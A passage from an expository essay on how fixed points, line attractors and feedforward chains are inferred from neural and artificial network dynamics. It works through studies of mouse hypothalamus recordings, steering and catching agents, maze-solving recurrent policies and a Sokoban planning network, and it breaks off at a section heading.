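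But if the first unit starts at 1 and the rest at 0, activity passes down the chain, and unit n is most active at t = n − 1. In a chain of 100 units, the summed activity is still 1.00 at t = 50 and 0.98 at t = 80, then falls to 0.49 at t = 100 and 0.03 at t = 120. A later part of the network that receives this sum can recover the stored value for about 80 units of time, although the network has no slow direction and its only fixed point is at zero. The error here comes from treating the eigenvalues as a complete description of memory, not from linearization, since the system is already linear.

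Neuroscientists take such chains seriously as an alternative to line attractors. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, note that the chains are less sensitive to errors in the connections, but can hold a memory only for a time proportional to the number of stages. This advantage in sensitivity depends on the error. If every connection is 1 per cent too weak, the memory fades by 1 per cent per unit of time in both networks. If every connection is 1 per cent too strong, the value in a line attractor grows without limit, but in a chain of 100 units it stays below three times its original size until it leaves the end.

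### Two mechanisms, one score

Qian and colleagues tested whether a common method of analysing brain recordings could distinguish the two mechanisms. They simulated two networks of 500 units that add up an input over time. One was an approximate line attractor, with one time constant of 1,000 and the rest at 1.25. The other was a chain with all its time constants at 1. Each stage of the chain was a pattern of activity across many units, so the chain was not visible in any one of them. Extra connections from every stage to the last one kept most of the activity in a few dimensions, as in the line attractor.

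They then recorded 5 per cent of the units, which is 25 from each network, and fitted a linear model with five dimensions. The fitting procedure received the exact input signal. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a single slow direction. To compare them, Qian and colleagues used the line attractor score:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

Here τ₁ is the longest time constant and τ₂ the second longest. A score of 1 means that τ₁ is twice τ₂, and researchers usually take anything above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. The line attractor should score about 9.6 and the chain 0, based on their true time constants. Both fitted models scored above 6, so the time constant of their slowest direction was more than 64 times the next longest.

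A small model can't contain a long chain of stages. Five stages can hold a memory for only about five units of time, while the simulated recording lasted 50. A five-dimensional model therefore needs a large time constant to reproduce activity that changes so slowly, even if the real network has none.

Qian and colleagues studied this effect mathematically by deriving the best-fitting smaller model for linear networks driven by random noise. In the simplest case, the analyst records only the last unit in a chain of D units, and the fitted model has a single time constant of about 2√(D/π). That is about 25 for 500 units and about 113 for 10,000, although no time constant in the real chain is longer than 1. If the analyst records a larger but fixed number of units, the model approaches a perfect line attractor as the chain gets longer.

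When only a small sample of units is recorded, the error is usually to find false slow directions rather than to miss real ones. This happens in non-normal networks. When the connection matrix is normal, the fitted time constants can't exceed the longest real one, and a good line attractor with symmetric connections still looks like one in a small sample. In a non-normal network with rank-2 connections (which confine the units' effects on each other to two dimensions), recording 5 per cent of the units produced a false line attractor. With rank-3 connections, it produced a false plane attractor.

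Nonlinear networks can give worse results, because a fitted model can have an unstable fixed point without its activity growing forever. Qian and colleagues fitted models to networks whose activity simply decayed, and some of the models had limit cycles while others had extra stable fixed points. For one type of network, all four fitting methods they tried produced false limit cycles. Giving the model 200 hidden units to represent unrecorded units didn't solve the problem.

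### A line attractor for aggression?

The score comes from a study of mice by Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. They analysed recordings from a part of the hypothalamus that can trigger attacks. A small microscope on each animal's head recorded individual neurons while another mouse was in its cage. Few of these neurons were active specifically during attacks, so Nair and colleagues looked for a signal in the population, using a model that switches between several linear systems.

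In all six mice, the model had one direction that was much slower than the rest, with an average time constant of over 100 seconds. The state moved along this line as a fight escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average position was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during mounting to show dominance, and 0.82 during attack. The activity stayed high after the intruder left. When a second intruder arrived, the state jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same place. Across 14 mice, the time constant explained 77 per cent of the variation in how much time the animals spent attacking.

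The score adds little to this evidence. In the study's main text, any score above 0 counts as a sign of a line attractor, although the threshold in the methods section is 1. The score is above 0 whenever the two longest time constants differ at all. A threshold of 1 is better, but a system with time constants of 2 seconds and 1 second would reach it without a long memory. The time constant of over 100 seconds is more informative, as is the comparison with a neighbouring region involved in mating, where the same method gave scores close to 0 and revealed rotating activity instead.

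None of this rules out a feedforward chain. Nair and colleagues used the fewest dimensions that captured 90 per cent of the variance, usually seven or eight, and Qian and colleagues show that choosing such a small model favours line attractors. A long chain could also keep its activity high after the intruder left. But if each stage had a time constant of a tenth of a second, a memory of 100 seconds would need about 1,000 stages, which makes a simple chain of fast neurons less plausible. Slow chemical signals could also sustain the activity. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues (2024) used gene editing to show that the slow dynamics depend on neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules in the brain.

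Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test would require disturbing the activity directly. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, using light to activate selected neurons in mice whose heads were held still while they watched other mice fight. Successive pulses to cells that contributed to the line added up and the activity persisted, but when the researchers pushed the state off the line, it quickly returned.

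Activity that persists after stimulation is much stronger evidence than a fitted model. In the simulated chain of Qian and colleagues, the last stage sends nothing to the others, so activity that experimenters add to that stage alone would fade in about one time constant. Persistent activity is therefore evidence against some kinds of chain. But light activates cells, so if each stage is a pattern across many cells, a pulse will also activate the earlier stages, whose effects last longer. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely experimenters would have to aim the stimulation to tell the two mechanisms apart.

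Even a real line attractor in this region wouldn't be a stored goal. Increasing stimulation of these neurons brings on sniffing, then mounting, then attack, so the stored value probably influences behaviour. But the evidence links that value to how aggressive the mouse is, not to an outcome the mouse is trying to reach.

### Choosing better disturbances

In *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) looked for the most informative places to stimulate. They simulated networks of 100 neurons whose main activity followed a three-dimensional linear system. The systems had the same eigenvalues but different angles between their eigenvectors. After each stimulation, a computer refitted the network and chose where to stimulate next.

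For strongly non-normal systems, the best method stimulated along each estimated left eigenvector equally often. It needed about 19 stimulations to match the accuracy that random stimulation reached after 1,000. The two-variable example shows why this helps, since a push on x₂ reveals much more about the slower direction than a push on x₁. The method was less efficient than the others at finding the full connection matrix. Müller and colleagues recorded every simulated neuron, so their result doesn't show how well targeted stimulation works when most neurons aren't recorded.

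### When every weight is known

Researchers who study an artificial network have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can usually read every weight and start the network in any state. This removes some errors and makes others easier to find:

| Source of error | Every weight and input known | Few units or a reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue at or near zero | Remains, but a longer run reveals the drift | Remains, and the estimated eigenvalue may be wrong |
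| State far from the fixed point | Remains, but easy to check | Hard to check, because the state may be far away in a hidden direction |
| Changing input | Remains if the analyst freezes the input | Worse, because hidden units act as an unknown input |
| Growth before decay | Calculable from the Jacobian | May look like a slow direction |
| False attractor from fitting | Absent if the analyst studies the network itself | Returns |

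The advantage disappears if the analyst replaces the network with a smaller model. Researchers may be tempted to do this with a large model, including a looped language model whose stability they want to judge from a few eigenvalues. Even if an analyst recorded all 500 units of the chain in Qian and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model that explained most of the variance would have at most two dimensions, and an analyst who used it would again mistake the chain for a line attractor.

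*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which provides simulated recordings with known dynamics, warns that a model can reproduce neural activity well without capturing the dynamics behind it. Similarly, *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concludes that recovering the hidden variables of a single nerve cell doesn't establish that a model has the right mechanism. Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model to automatically write and improve candidate models of a simulated zebrafish. The most accurate models beat established forecasting methods but got the connections wrong and failed on an unfamiliar stimulus. When the search also received a list of which connections existed, it recovered their signs and strengths closely.

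Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* that different connections can produce identical dynamics in low-rank networks, so even perfect knowledge of the dynamics may not identify the connections. They therefore estimate a range of possible connections instead of a single set. An analyst who has the real weights doesn't face this problem unless they rely only on a reduced model.

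An analyst with access to the whole network can also test the reduced method before relying on it. If a five-dimensional model seems to store a target as a position along a line, the analyst can move the full network's state along that line and let the network run. The change will last if the line is a true attractor. If the line came only from the fitting, the change may fade within a few steps, or last for a while and then vanish when it reaches the end of a chain.

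## What do the dynamics of trained agents look like?

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its network and environment form a closed loop. Even an analyst who knows every weight can misjudge the agent by studying the network alone, because the state the agent works towards may be stable only in the combined system. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer argues in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the proper unit of analysis is the brain, body and environment together.

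### A steering agent

Suppose an agent's heading is θ, and it turns according to

θ′ = −sin(θ − g)

where g is the direction it is supposed to face. It stops turning at two headings, θ = g and θ = g + π, which points directly away from g. The slope of the right-hand side is −cos(θ − g). That is −1 at g, which makes g stable, and +1 at g + π, which makes the opposite heading unstable. An agent that starts at right angles to g is 40 degrees off after one unit of time and 6 degrees off after three. One that starts 179 degrees off takes almost five units just to reach a right angle.

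Now let a network with one unit, h, set the rate of turning:

θ′ = h

h′ = (−h − sin(θ − g))/τ

Here τ is the unit's time constant. To study the network alone, we freeze its input by holding θ constant, and h then settles at −sin(θ − g). If we hold the agent at right angles to g, the fixed point is a command to keep turning at full speed. The unit settles at zero whether the agent faces g or directly away from it. The eigenvalue is −1/τ at every heading, so the frozen network's stability doesn't distinguish the goal heading from the opposite one.

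The two headings do differ in stability in the combined system. With τ = 0.1, the eigenvalues at the goal g are about −1.13 and −8.87, so it is an attractor. At the opposite heading, g + π, they are about 0.92 and −10.92, so it is a saddle. If τ is above 0.25, the eigenvalues at g are complex and the agent swings past g before settling, which analysis of the frozen network does not reveal. A feedforward controller could produce the original equation with no attractor of its own.

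An attractor in the combined system isn't enough to show a goal either. A compass needle in thick oil follows the same equation, with north as g. The agent differs from the needle because its turning depends on its controller and on the g stored there, as a room's temperature depends on the thermostat and its setting. A circuit in the fruit fly's brain appears to steer in a similar way. The needle illustrates Beer's warning, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

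Coupling can also produce activity that a network could never produce alone. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) describes simulated agents with one-variable nervous systems. A continuous system with one variable can't oscillate under constant input, and an isolated agent's activity quickly settled at a fixed point. When two agents interacted through their bodies, their activity oscillated but never quite settled into a limit cycle. Analyzing either network with its input held constant would not have revealed the oscillation.

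### An agent that catches circles

Beer set out the general approach in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction* (1995), which treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. An agent fits its environment if the trajectories of the combined system satisfy a given constraint. Checking such a constraint is a useful alternative to looking for an attractor, because a constraint can apply to something that happens only once.

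*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) applied the approach to an agent that moves sideways while objects fall towards it. The agent has seven distance sensors and a network of 14 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. It moved under the object, scanned from side to side, and then either stopped beneath it or moved away.

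To find out how the agent did this, Beer froze the object at each position in the agent's field of view and calculated where the network would settle. He found only fixed points, each of which gave a constant sideways speed. The combined system of agent and object has 16 variables, including the object's horizontal and vertical positions relative to the agent. It has no fixed points or limit cycles because the object never stops falling, so a search for attractors in it would find none, even though the agent reliably ends up under circles.

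During a trial, the fixed point keeps moving and the network's state lags behind it, as in the Continuous Thought Machine. The lag makes the agent overshoot the object, which produces the scanning. Performance dropped sharply when Beer reduced the lag by shortening the time constants of the neurons between the sensors and the motors, so the lag was part of the mechanism.

The frozen fixed points were still useful for predicting mistakes. For some object positions, the frozen network settles at a sideways speed of zero, and the agent gets trapped there if its state has time to reach that fixed point. The range of such positions grows with the object's width. The agent already caught some objects about 40 units wide that it should have avoided. Beer predicted that it would also catch diamonds in two ranges of width above the normal 42 units, and it did, starting at about 48 and 59 units.

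Beer also swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The outcome changed back and forth depending on when he made the swap, and the agent did not firmly commit to catching or avoiding the object until it had almost finished doing so. An analyst looking for an early, stable decision somewhere in the network would not have found one.

### Balancing a pendulum

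The steering agent's goal could have been a natural resting place, like north for the compass needle. A pendulum balanced upright is different, because it falls unless something holds it there. Near the top, a simplified pendulum obeys

φ′ = φ + u

where φ is the angle from upright and u is the motor's push. Without a push, any tilt grows. A controller that applies u = −2φ turns the equation into φ′ = −φ, so the upright position becomes stable. The controller has to be responsible for this, because the pendulum alone would do the opposite.

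Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, tracked the fixed points of recurrent networks as they learned to control a pendulum. The networks had 64 recurrent units each and were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it receives. In the networks that observed only the pendulum's angle, the states formed a ring that represented that angle. A stable fixed point appeared first and gradually moved towards the part of the ring that represented the upright position. An unstable fixed point appeared later and moved to the part that represented hanging down. This is the reverse of the pendulum's own dynamics, in which the upright position is unstable and the hanging position is stable.

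Huang and colleagues conclude that the fixed points help the agent represent its goal. In five training runs, the closer the stable fixed point was to its final position, the closer the reward was to its final level. This correlation is weak evidence, because both distances are measured from the end of training and shrink as training proceeds, so they would be correlated even if the fixed point had no effect on the reward.

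Huang and colleagues also don't specify which input they held constant when searching for fixed points. If it was the input for an upright pendulum, the stable point may show only that the network gives a steady response when that input doesn't change. The frozen steering network was just as stable when the agent faced the wrong way. One could test this directly by holding the controller's state away from the fixed point and seeing whether the pendulum balances at a different angle.

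### What a navigating agent remembers

An agent's attractors can also store information that helps it reach a goal without storing the goal itself. In *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, Xu and Barak (2020) built agents that look for a reward in a 15-by-15-cell arena. Each agent sees only the eight cells around it and receives a separate signal indicating which of two places holds the reward.

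Xu and Barak trained the networks in two stages. In the first, the agent wandered at random without reward. Some networks learned to report their position, and others learned to report which wall they had last met. A third group had random connections and skipped this stage. In the second stage, the agents learned to find the reward, but training changed only the output weights, which turn the network's state into a value for each possible move.

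Finding the attractors was awkward because these agents never stand still and each network receives its own last move as an input. Xu and Barak therefore replaced that input with the average of the four possible moves and let the network run. Networks trained on position drifted onto a smooth arrangement of slow points, with nearby points for nearby positions. These points formed something closer to four sheets than one, with a sheet for each wall the agent might have met last. Networks trained on walls had four separate points, one per wall. The random networks had no obvious slow points.

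The settling time affects this picture. Xu and Barak chose it by checking how well the resulting states revealed the agent's position in new runs. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, and they judged that running longer led to irrelevant fixed points. This method is reasonable for finding the states that matter in a short task, but it favours states that contain the information the analyst is looking for. The agent also never receives the average move as an input in normal operation.

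The two kinds of attractor suited different tasks. Agents that tracked position did better when obstacles appeared in new places, because they could go around them. Agents that remembered walls did better when the arena changed size, because they could follow a sequence such as walking to one wall and then along another. One position-tracking agent scored 0.91 in the ordinary arena but −0.36 in arenas rescaled in both directions. (A score near 1 means a nearly direct route, and a failed trial counts as −1.)

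The agents' behavior did not require an attractor at the reward. The network's internal connections formed before the agent encountered any reward, and the attractors stored where the agent was or what it had seen. An external signal indicated the reward's location, and the output weights turned the remembered information into moves. Some of the random networks also performed reasonably well using a brief memory of the last wall, so an agent can reach a goal without any clear attractors in its network.

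### Reward, oscillation and performance

If learning from reward made networks pursue goals, it might leave a recognizable pattern in their dynamics. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained by reinforcement learning with networks trained by supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer for every step. Every network had 250 ReLU units and was trained on a decision task like Mante's until it reached 95 per cent accuracy.

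Kononov and colleagues then kept the stimulus on for much longer than in a normal trial and waited for the activity to settle. Networks trained by supervised learning nearly always reached a fixed point. Those trained by reinforcement learning often kept oscillating in a pattern that never exactly repeated, especially when the evidence was weak. These networks still used two stable fixed points to hold the final choice, so the oscillation occurred only while processing the stimulus.

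A wider initial spread of weights made oscillations much more common after reinforcement learning, but had little effect after supervised learning. Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help to combine evidence, but acknowledge that they might be a by-product, since nobody has tested whether suppressing them hurts performance. The study also compared only one reinforcement learning algorithm with one supervised algorithm.

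The more serious limitation for the question of goals is that the task has no real closed loop. The network's choice earns a reward but doesn't change the evidence it receives during the trial. Both groups also learned to do the same thing equally well. An oscillation may therefore indicate how a network was trained, but it doesn't show what outcome the network is working towards.

Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the fixed points of better and worse agents. Each agent moves a bucket to catch bags from a hidden helicopter. In one condition, the helicopter has a one-in-eight chance of jumping to a new place on each trial, so the agent should respond quickly to a surprising bag. In the other, the helicopter drifts slowly and one bag in eight lands at random, so the agent should ignore surprises.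 The researchers varied four training settings and trained 50 agents for each combination they tested.

Agents that distinguished the two conditions well tended to have more unstable fixed points in the first condition than in the second. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the unstable directions amplify important surprises, and in some cases the state did move along them. But the correlation with performance was close to zero in one of the four settings and only between 0.1 and 0.2 in the other three, where the fixed points accounted for 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in performance.

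The number of stable fixed points was almost unrelated to the agents' performance. A search for goals that covered only attractors would therefore have missed the unstable points, the only ones with any connection to performance. The fixed-point search held every input at zero except the cue for the condition, so it left out the bucket, the bags and the errors that the agent responds to when it acts.

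### Cycles in mazes and games

The broadest claim about attractors in trained agents comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Their agents solved mazes and played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The mazes were 10 cells by 10, with about 30 per cent of the cells blocked, and the agent saw only its own cell and the eight around it.

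Li and colleagues trained vanilla recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba (a more recent recurrent design) with two very different methods. PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that follows gradients. Evolution strategies tries random changes to the weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that score best.

Every agent attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. When it reached the exit, it went back to the start but kept its hidden state (its network's internal state), so it could use what it had learned. Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state followed a closed loop during each attempt, typically ending within about 10⁻⁵ of where it began. If the researchers disturbed the hidden state or moved the agent, the hidden state usually returned to the same loop.

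To measure stability, the researchers ran each agent twice from almost identical states and compared the two runs for 1,000 steps. They used the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, which is the Lyapunov exponent calculated over a limited number of steps. For example, if the distance between the runs falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, the indicator is about −0.0046. Values for trained agents clustered below zero in every reported combination of task, training method and network. Untrained networks with random weights had positive values, so small differences between their runs grew.

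For one maze agent, Li and colleagues also calculated eigenvalues at 50 successive states and found that all had negative real parts. This adds little, because they left out the observations. The network with two alternating inputs in the previous section was unstable even though its eigenvalues were stable at every step. The Lyapunov indicator is better evidence because it follows complete runs, but a negative value doesn't identify a cycle, since a network that settles at a fixed point also has one.

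### A cycle without a goal

Li and colleagues explain the cycles by combining two facts. The agent faces the same maze in every episode, so its observations repeat, and its network contracts, meaning that different states move closer together under the same input. A single unit is enough to show what follows:

x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + u(t)

Suppose each episode lasts four steps, and the input u is 1 at the first step and 0 at the other three. x converges to the cycle 1.067, 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 from any starting state. Any difference between two runs halves at every step, so the Lyapunov indicator is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The unit has a stable cycle and a negative indicator, but it has no task, was not trained and does not affect its input.

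Li and colleagues give a short general proof. If every step multiplies the distance between two states by at most c, where c < 1, then an episode of T steps multiplies it by at most cᵀ. States at the start of successive episodes therefore converge to a single point, and the network repeats the same cycle from there. The proof doesn't involve rewards, goals or learning, so the cycle by itself can't be evidence of a goal.

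Contraction isn't a sign of a goal. According to *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, even an untrained Continuous Thought Machine contracts near its fixed points. The median size of its largest eigenvalue was 0.05 before training and 0.15 after. In Li and colleagues' agents, contraction did distinguish trained networks from random ones, but that difference depends on the network's design and initial weights.

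The exceptions also fit the explanation based on repetition. In two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, disturbed agents took much longer to return to a stable pattern, and some made long excursions. These games have moving enemies or fish, so the observations don't repeat as neatly as in a maze. The agents still had outcomes to achieve, but their cycles were weaker. Li and colleagues accept that agents in tasks without repeated episodes might have fixed points or chaotic activity instead.

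Li and colleagues argue that the cycles do not merely reflect the environment, because the agent's actions have to recreate the observations that drive its network. To check this, they recorded the observations from one successful episode and replayed them in a loop to the network, starting it from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept only the states that had settled into a cycle and produced the same actions as in the recording. Most of the cycles did not produce those actions, and Li and colleagues call these "ghost orbits". They are unrelated to the ghosts that a search for fixed points can find.

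This check rules out the kind of passive cycle in my one-unit example, but not every cycle without a goal. An agent that walked into the same wall until time ran out would also recreate its own observations in each episode. More interestingly, the same observations led to many different cycles. A network that contracted everywhere would have only one, so these networks must have several separate regions of contraction. Their hidden states can therefore retain something that the current observations don't determine.

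### What the cycles contain

Li and colleagues next compared the cycles with the agents' routes. They turned each route into a map whose cells were brighter nearer the route, so similar routes had similar maps. They then looked for pairs of directions, one for the maps and one for the hidden states, along which the two varied together. In every setup they compared, the first ten pairs had correlations above 0.7. Distances between routes also correlated with distances between cycles, at 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes and 0.75 for GRU agents in the game Jumper.

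The analysis represents each cycle only by its average state, so it shows that similar routes go with similar average states. It does not show that the cycles have similar shapes, although the study describes the result as a match between behaviour and the geometry of the cycles. Some match is to be expected, because similar routes often produce similar observations, which drive the network.

The control experiment doesn't exclude this explanation. Li and colleagues generated random states and adjusted them to give the same actions as the trained agent. The correlations collapsed after the third pair of directions, so matching the agent's actions isn't enough to produce the result. But the random states didn't come from a network that received the agent's observations. An untrained, contracting network that received those observations would be a fairer comparison.

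Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the agent's hidden state. An agent in a new maze usually needs about 250 steps to explore and settle on a good route. When they started it with a hidden state from an agent that had already settled, it needed only about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions most closely correlated with the routes and randomized the rest. When they randomized those directions and kept the others, it needed about 250 again.

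So the hidden state contains information that the agent uses to reach the exit, mainly in the directions the researchers identified. This information could be the exit's location, a map of the maze or a sequence of moves. Starting the agent from a different cell would help to separate these possibilities, since a fixed sequence of moves would take it to the wrong place, while an agent whose hidden state encoded the exit's location could look for another route.

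## Do planning networks reach a plan by settling into a stable state?

Researchers can read the future moves of an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban directly from its state, so they know more about what it stores than about what the maze agents store. This makes it a good case for asking whether a network settles into a plan.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

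Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. The network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. They didn't give it a model of the game or examples of plans.

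The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the level. For every move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through its layers. Each tick uses the same picture of the level, and the output of the third layer goes back to the first. After the third tick, the network chooses a move and keeps its state for the next move. The layers use kernels, which are small grids of weights that are the same at every square and connect each square only to its neighbours. Information therefore spreads one square at a time, except through a summary of the whole grid.

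### Time to think

Experimenters can give the agent extra thinking time by showing it the same picture several times and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six such steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

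A probe, a simple linear model trained on the network's state, predicted which way a box would next move from each square. It predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. During the thinking steps, the predicted paths became longer and more accurate even though the picture stayed the same, so the improvement came from the network's own dynamics.

The agent also gets extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a small loop without touching a box, although every move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level. The predicted plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at similar moments outside them. Giving the agent six steps to compute before it moved removed about three quarters of the early loops. Unlike the limit cycles of the maze agents, these loops repeat only the agent's position, while the plan inside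 the network keeps changing. But the agent also walks in loops until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, so a loop alone doesn't show that it is planning.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a probe was unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many represent a direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

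They call 59 of the 96 channels "path channels". Twenty cover box movements, ten cover agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store an earlier and a later push in different directions for the same square.

Since the plan is visible in the channels, the weights between them show how the network builds it:

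1. Kernels that respond to the picture start short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extension kernels copy activity to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels turn corners, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
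4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

One 20-by-20 level illustrates the third step. A path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a fork, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative activity spread from the wall back towards the fork, and the other branch then grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path did not fade and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a path had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

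### Erasing, editing and strengthening the plan

To test whether the agent needs the stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could recompute from the previous observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

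They then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, in 10,000 situations:

| What the researchers edited | Cases in which the action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
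| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The scores of nearly 100 per cent provide little evidence about planning, because those channels lie just before the output. The 86.3 per cent for box movements is more interesting, but the measure is generous, since an edit counts as a success if it can produce any one of the alternative moves. The earlier probe scored 82.5 per cent on the corresponding measure, but averaged only 49.3 per cent over individual alternatives.

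The third test used the mechanism to repair a failure. On large levels, the original network's paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the recurrent kernels, which include the extension kernels, by a constant. The main text of the paper gives a factor of 1.4 for solving a level of 40 by 40 squares, but its appendix attributes that success to a factor of 1.2. At 1.4, according to the appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. The factor of 1.2 also let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. (For levels of this size, the researchers had to replace the network's output stage with a small probe that reads off the next move.)

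The factor is delicate because its effect compounds from square to square. Suppose each square passes on 85 per cent of a path's strength to the next. After ten squares 20 per cent is left, and after 30 less than 1 per cent. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85 per cent to 102 per cent, so the path no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119 per cent, and stray activity grows too. The one-unit network crossed the same kind of threshold when w passed 1.

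### Is the finished plan an attractor?

The researchers found the plan by reading channels and weights. Neither paper reports a search for fixed points or an analysis of the Jacobian, so whether the plan is an attractor remains open, although the competition between rival paths looks very much like a choice between two basins of attraction.

Two units are enough to reproduce that competition. Let a be the strength of a "down" path at a square and b the strength of a "right" path, with

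a(t+1) = tanh(1.25 · a(t) − 0.75 · b(t))

b(t+1) = tanh(1.25 · b(t) − 0.75 · a(t))

The fixed point at (0, 0) is a saddle. The Jacobian there has an eigenvalue of 0.5 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1), so activity that the two paths share dies away and any difference between them grows. If they start at 0.30 and 0.25, they reach 0.22 and −0.16 after three steps and 0.85 and −0.85 after six. The stronger path always wins, and the attractors are at (0.958, −0.958) and (−0.958, 0.958). Without the inhibition, both paths settle at the same value, 0.71.

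Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same contrast in a level with two equally good routes. Normally the slightly stronger route took over within a couple of steps. When they removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Their experiment that came closest to testing for basins used a level with a short route of 7 squares and a long one of 13. They started the network with both routes drawn in its state, except for the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, but the long one arrived with stronger activity and suppressed the other. When they left three squares unfinished on the long route and two on the short one, the short one became the plan. The level was the same in both cases, so the starting state determined the outcome, as it would with two basins. But two starting states in one level are too few to map a basin, and the experiment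 doesn't show whether either plan would have lasted indefinitely.

In this experiment, the network normally picks short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares lengths. Even if both finished routes were attractors, listing them wouldn't fully explain the preference, which depends on what happens before the network settles.

The earlier probe experiments give similar but ambiguous evidence. When two plans were equally good, editing the state could make the agent stick to one of them. When the edit imposed a worse plan, the agent usually returned to a better one after the editing stopped. An attractor could explain this return, but the researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the old plan remained and could also have restored the edited part.

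Thinking steps make it easy to test whether the network settles, because they already hold the input constant. An experimenter could show the agent one picture for several hundred steps and measure how far its state moves at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the length and accuracy of the plan during thinking, but a plan can stop growing while the state continues to drift. Performance falls slightly beyond 16 steps, which is a reason to doubt that the network has settled by then, since more thinking would make no difference if it had.

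Some channels are most active at a particular tick, so the state might repeat every three ticks instead of staying constant. The measurement should therefore compare states a whole move apart. If the network does settle, the experimenter could start it from many states to count the final plans, then look for saddles between them, as Sussillo and Barak did for the flip-flop. The full state has 19,200 numbers, so its Jacobian is large but manageable. The same analysis could find the kernel strength at which a good plan becomes unstable or a bad one becomes stable. The network may settle on an invalid plan, as the loop at a factor of 1.4 suggests. Some networks trained on Sudoku also settle into false solutions.

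### What stability would say about the goal

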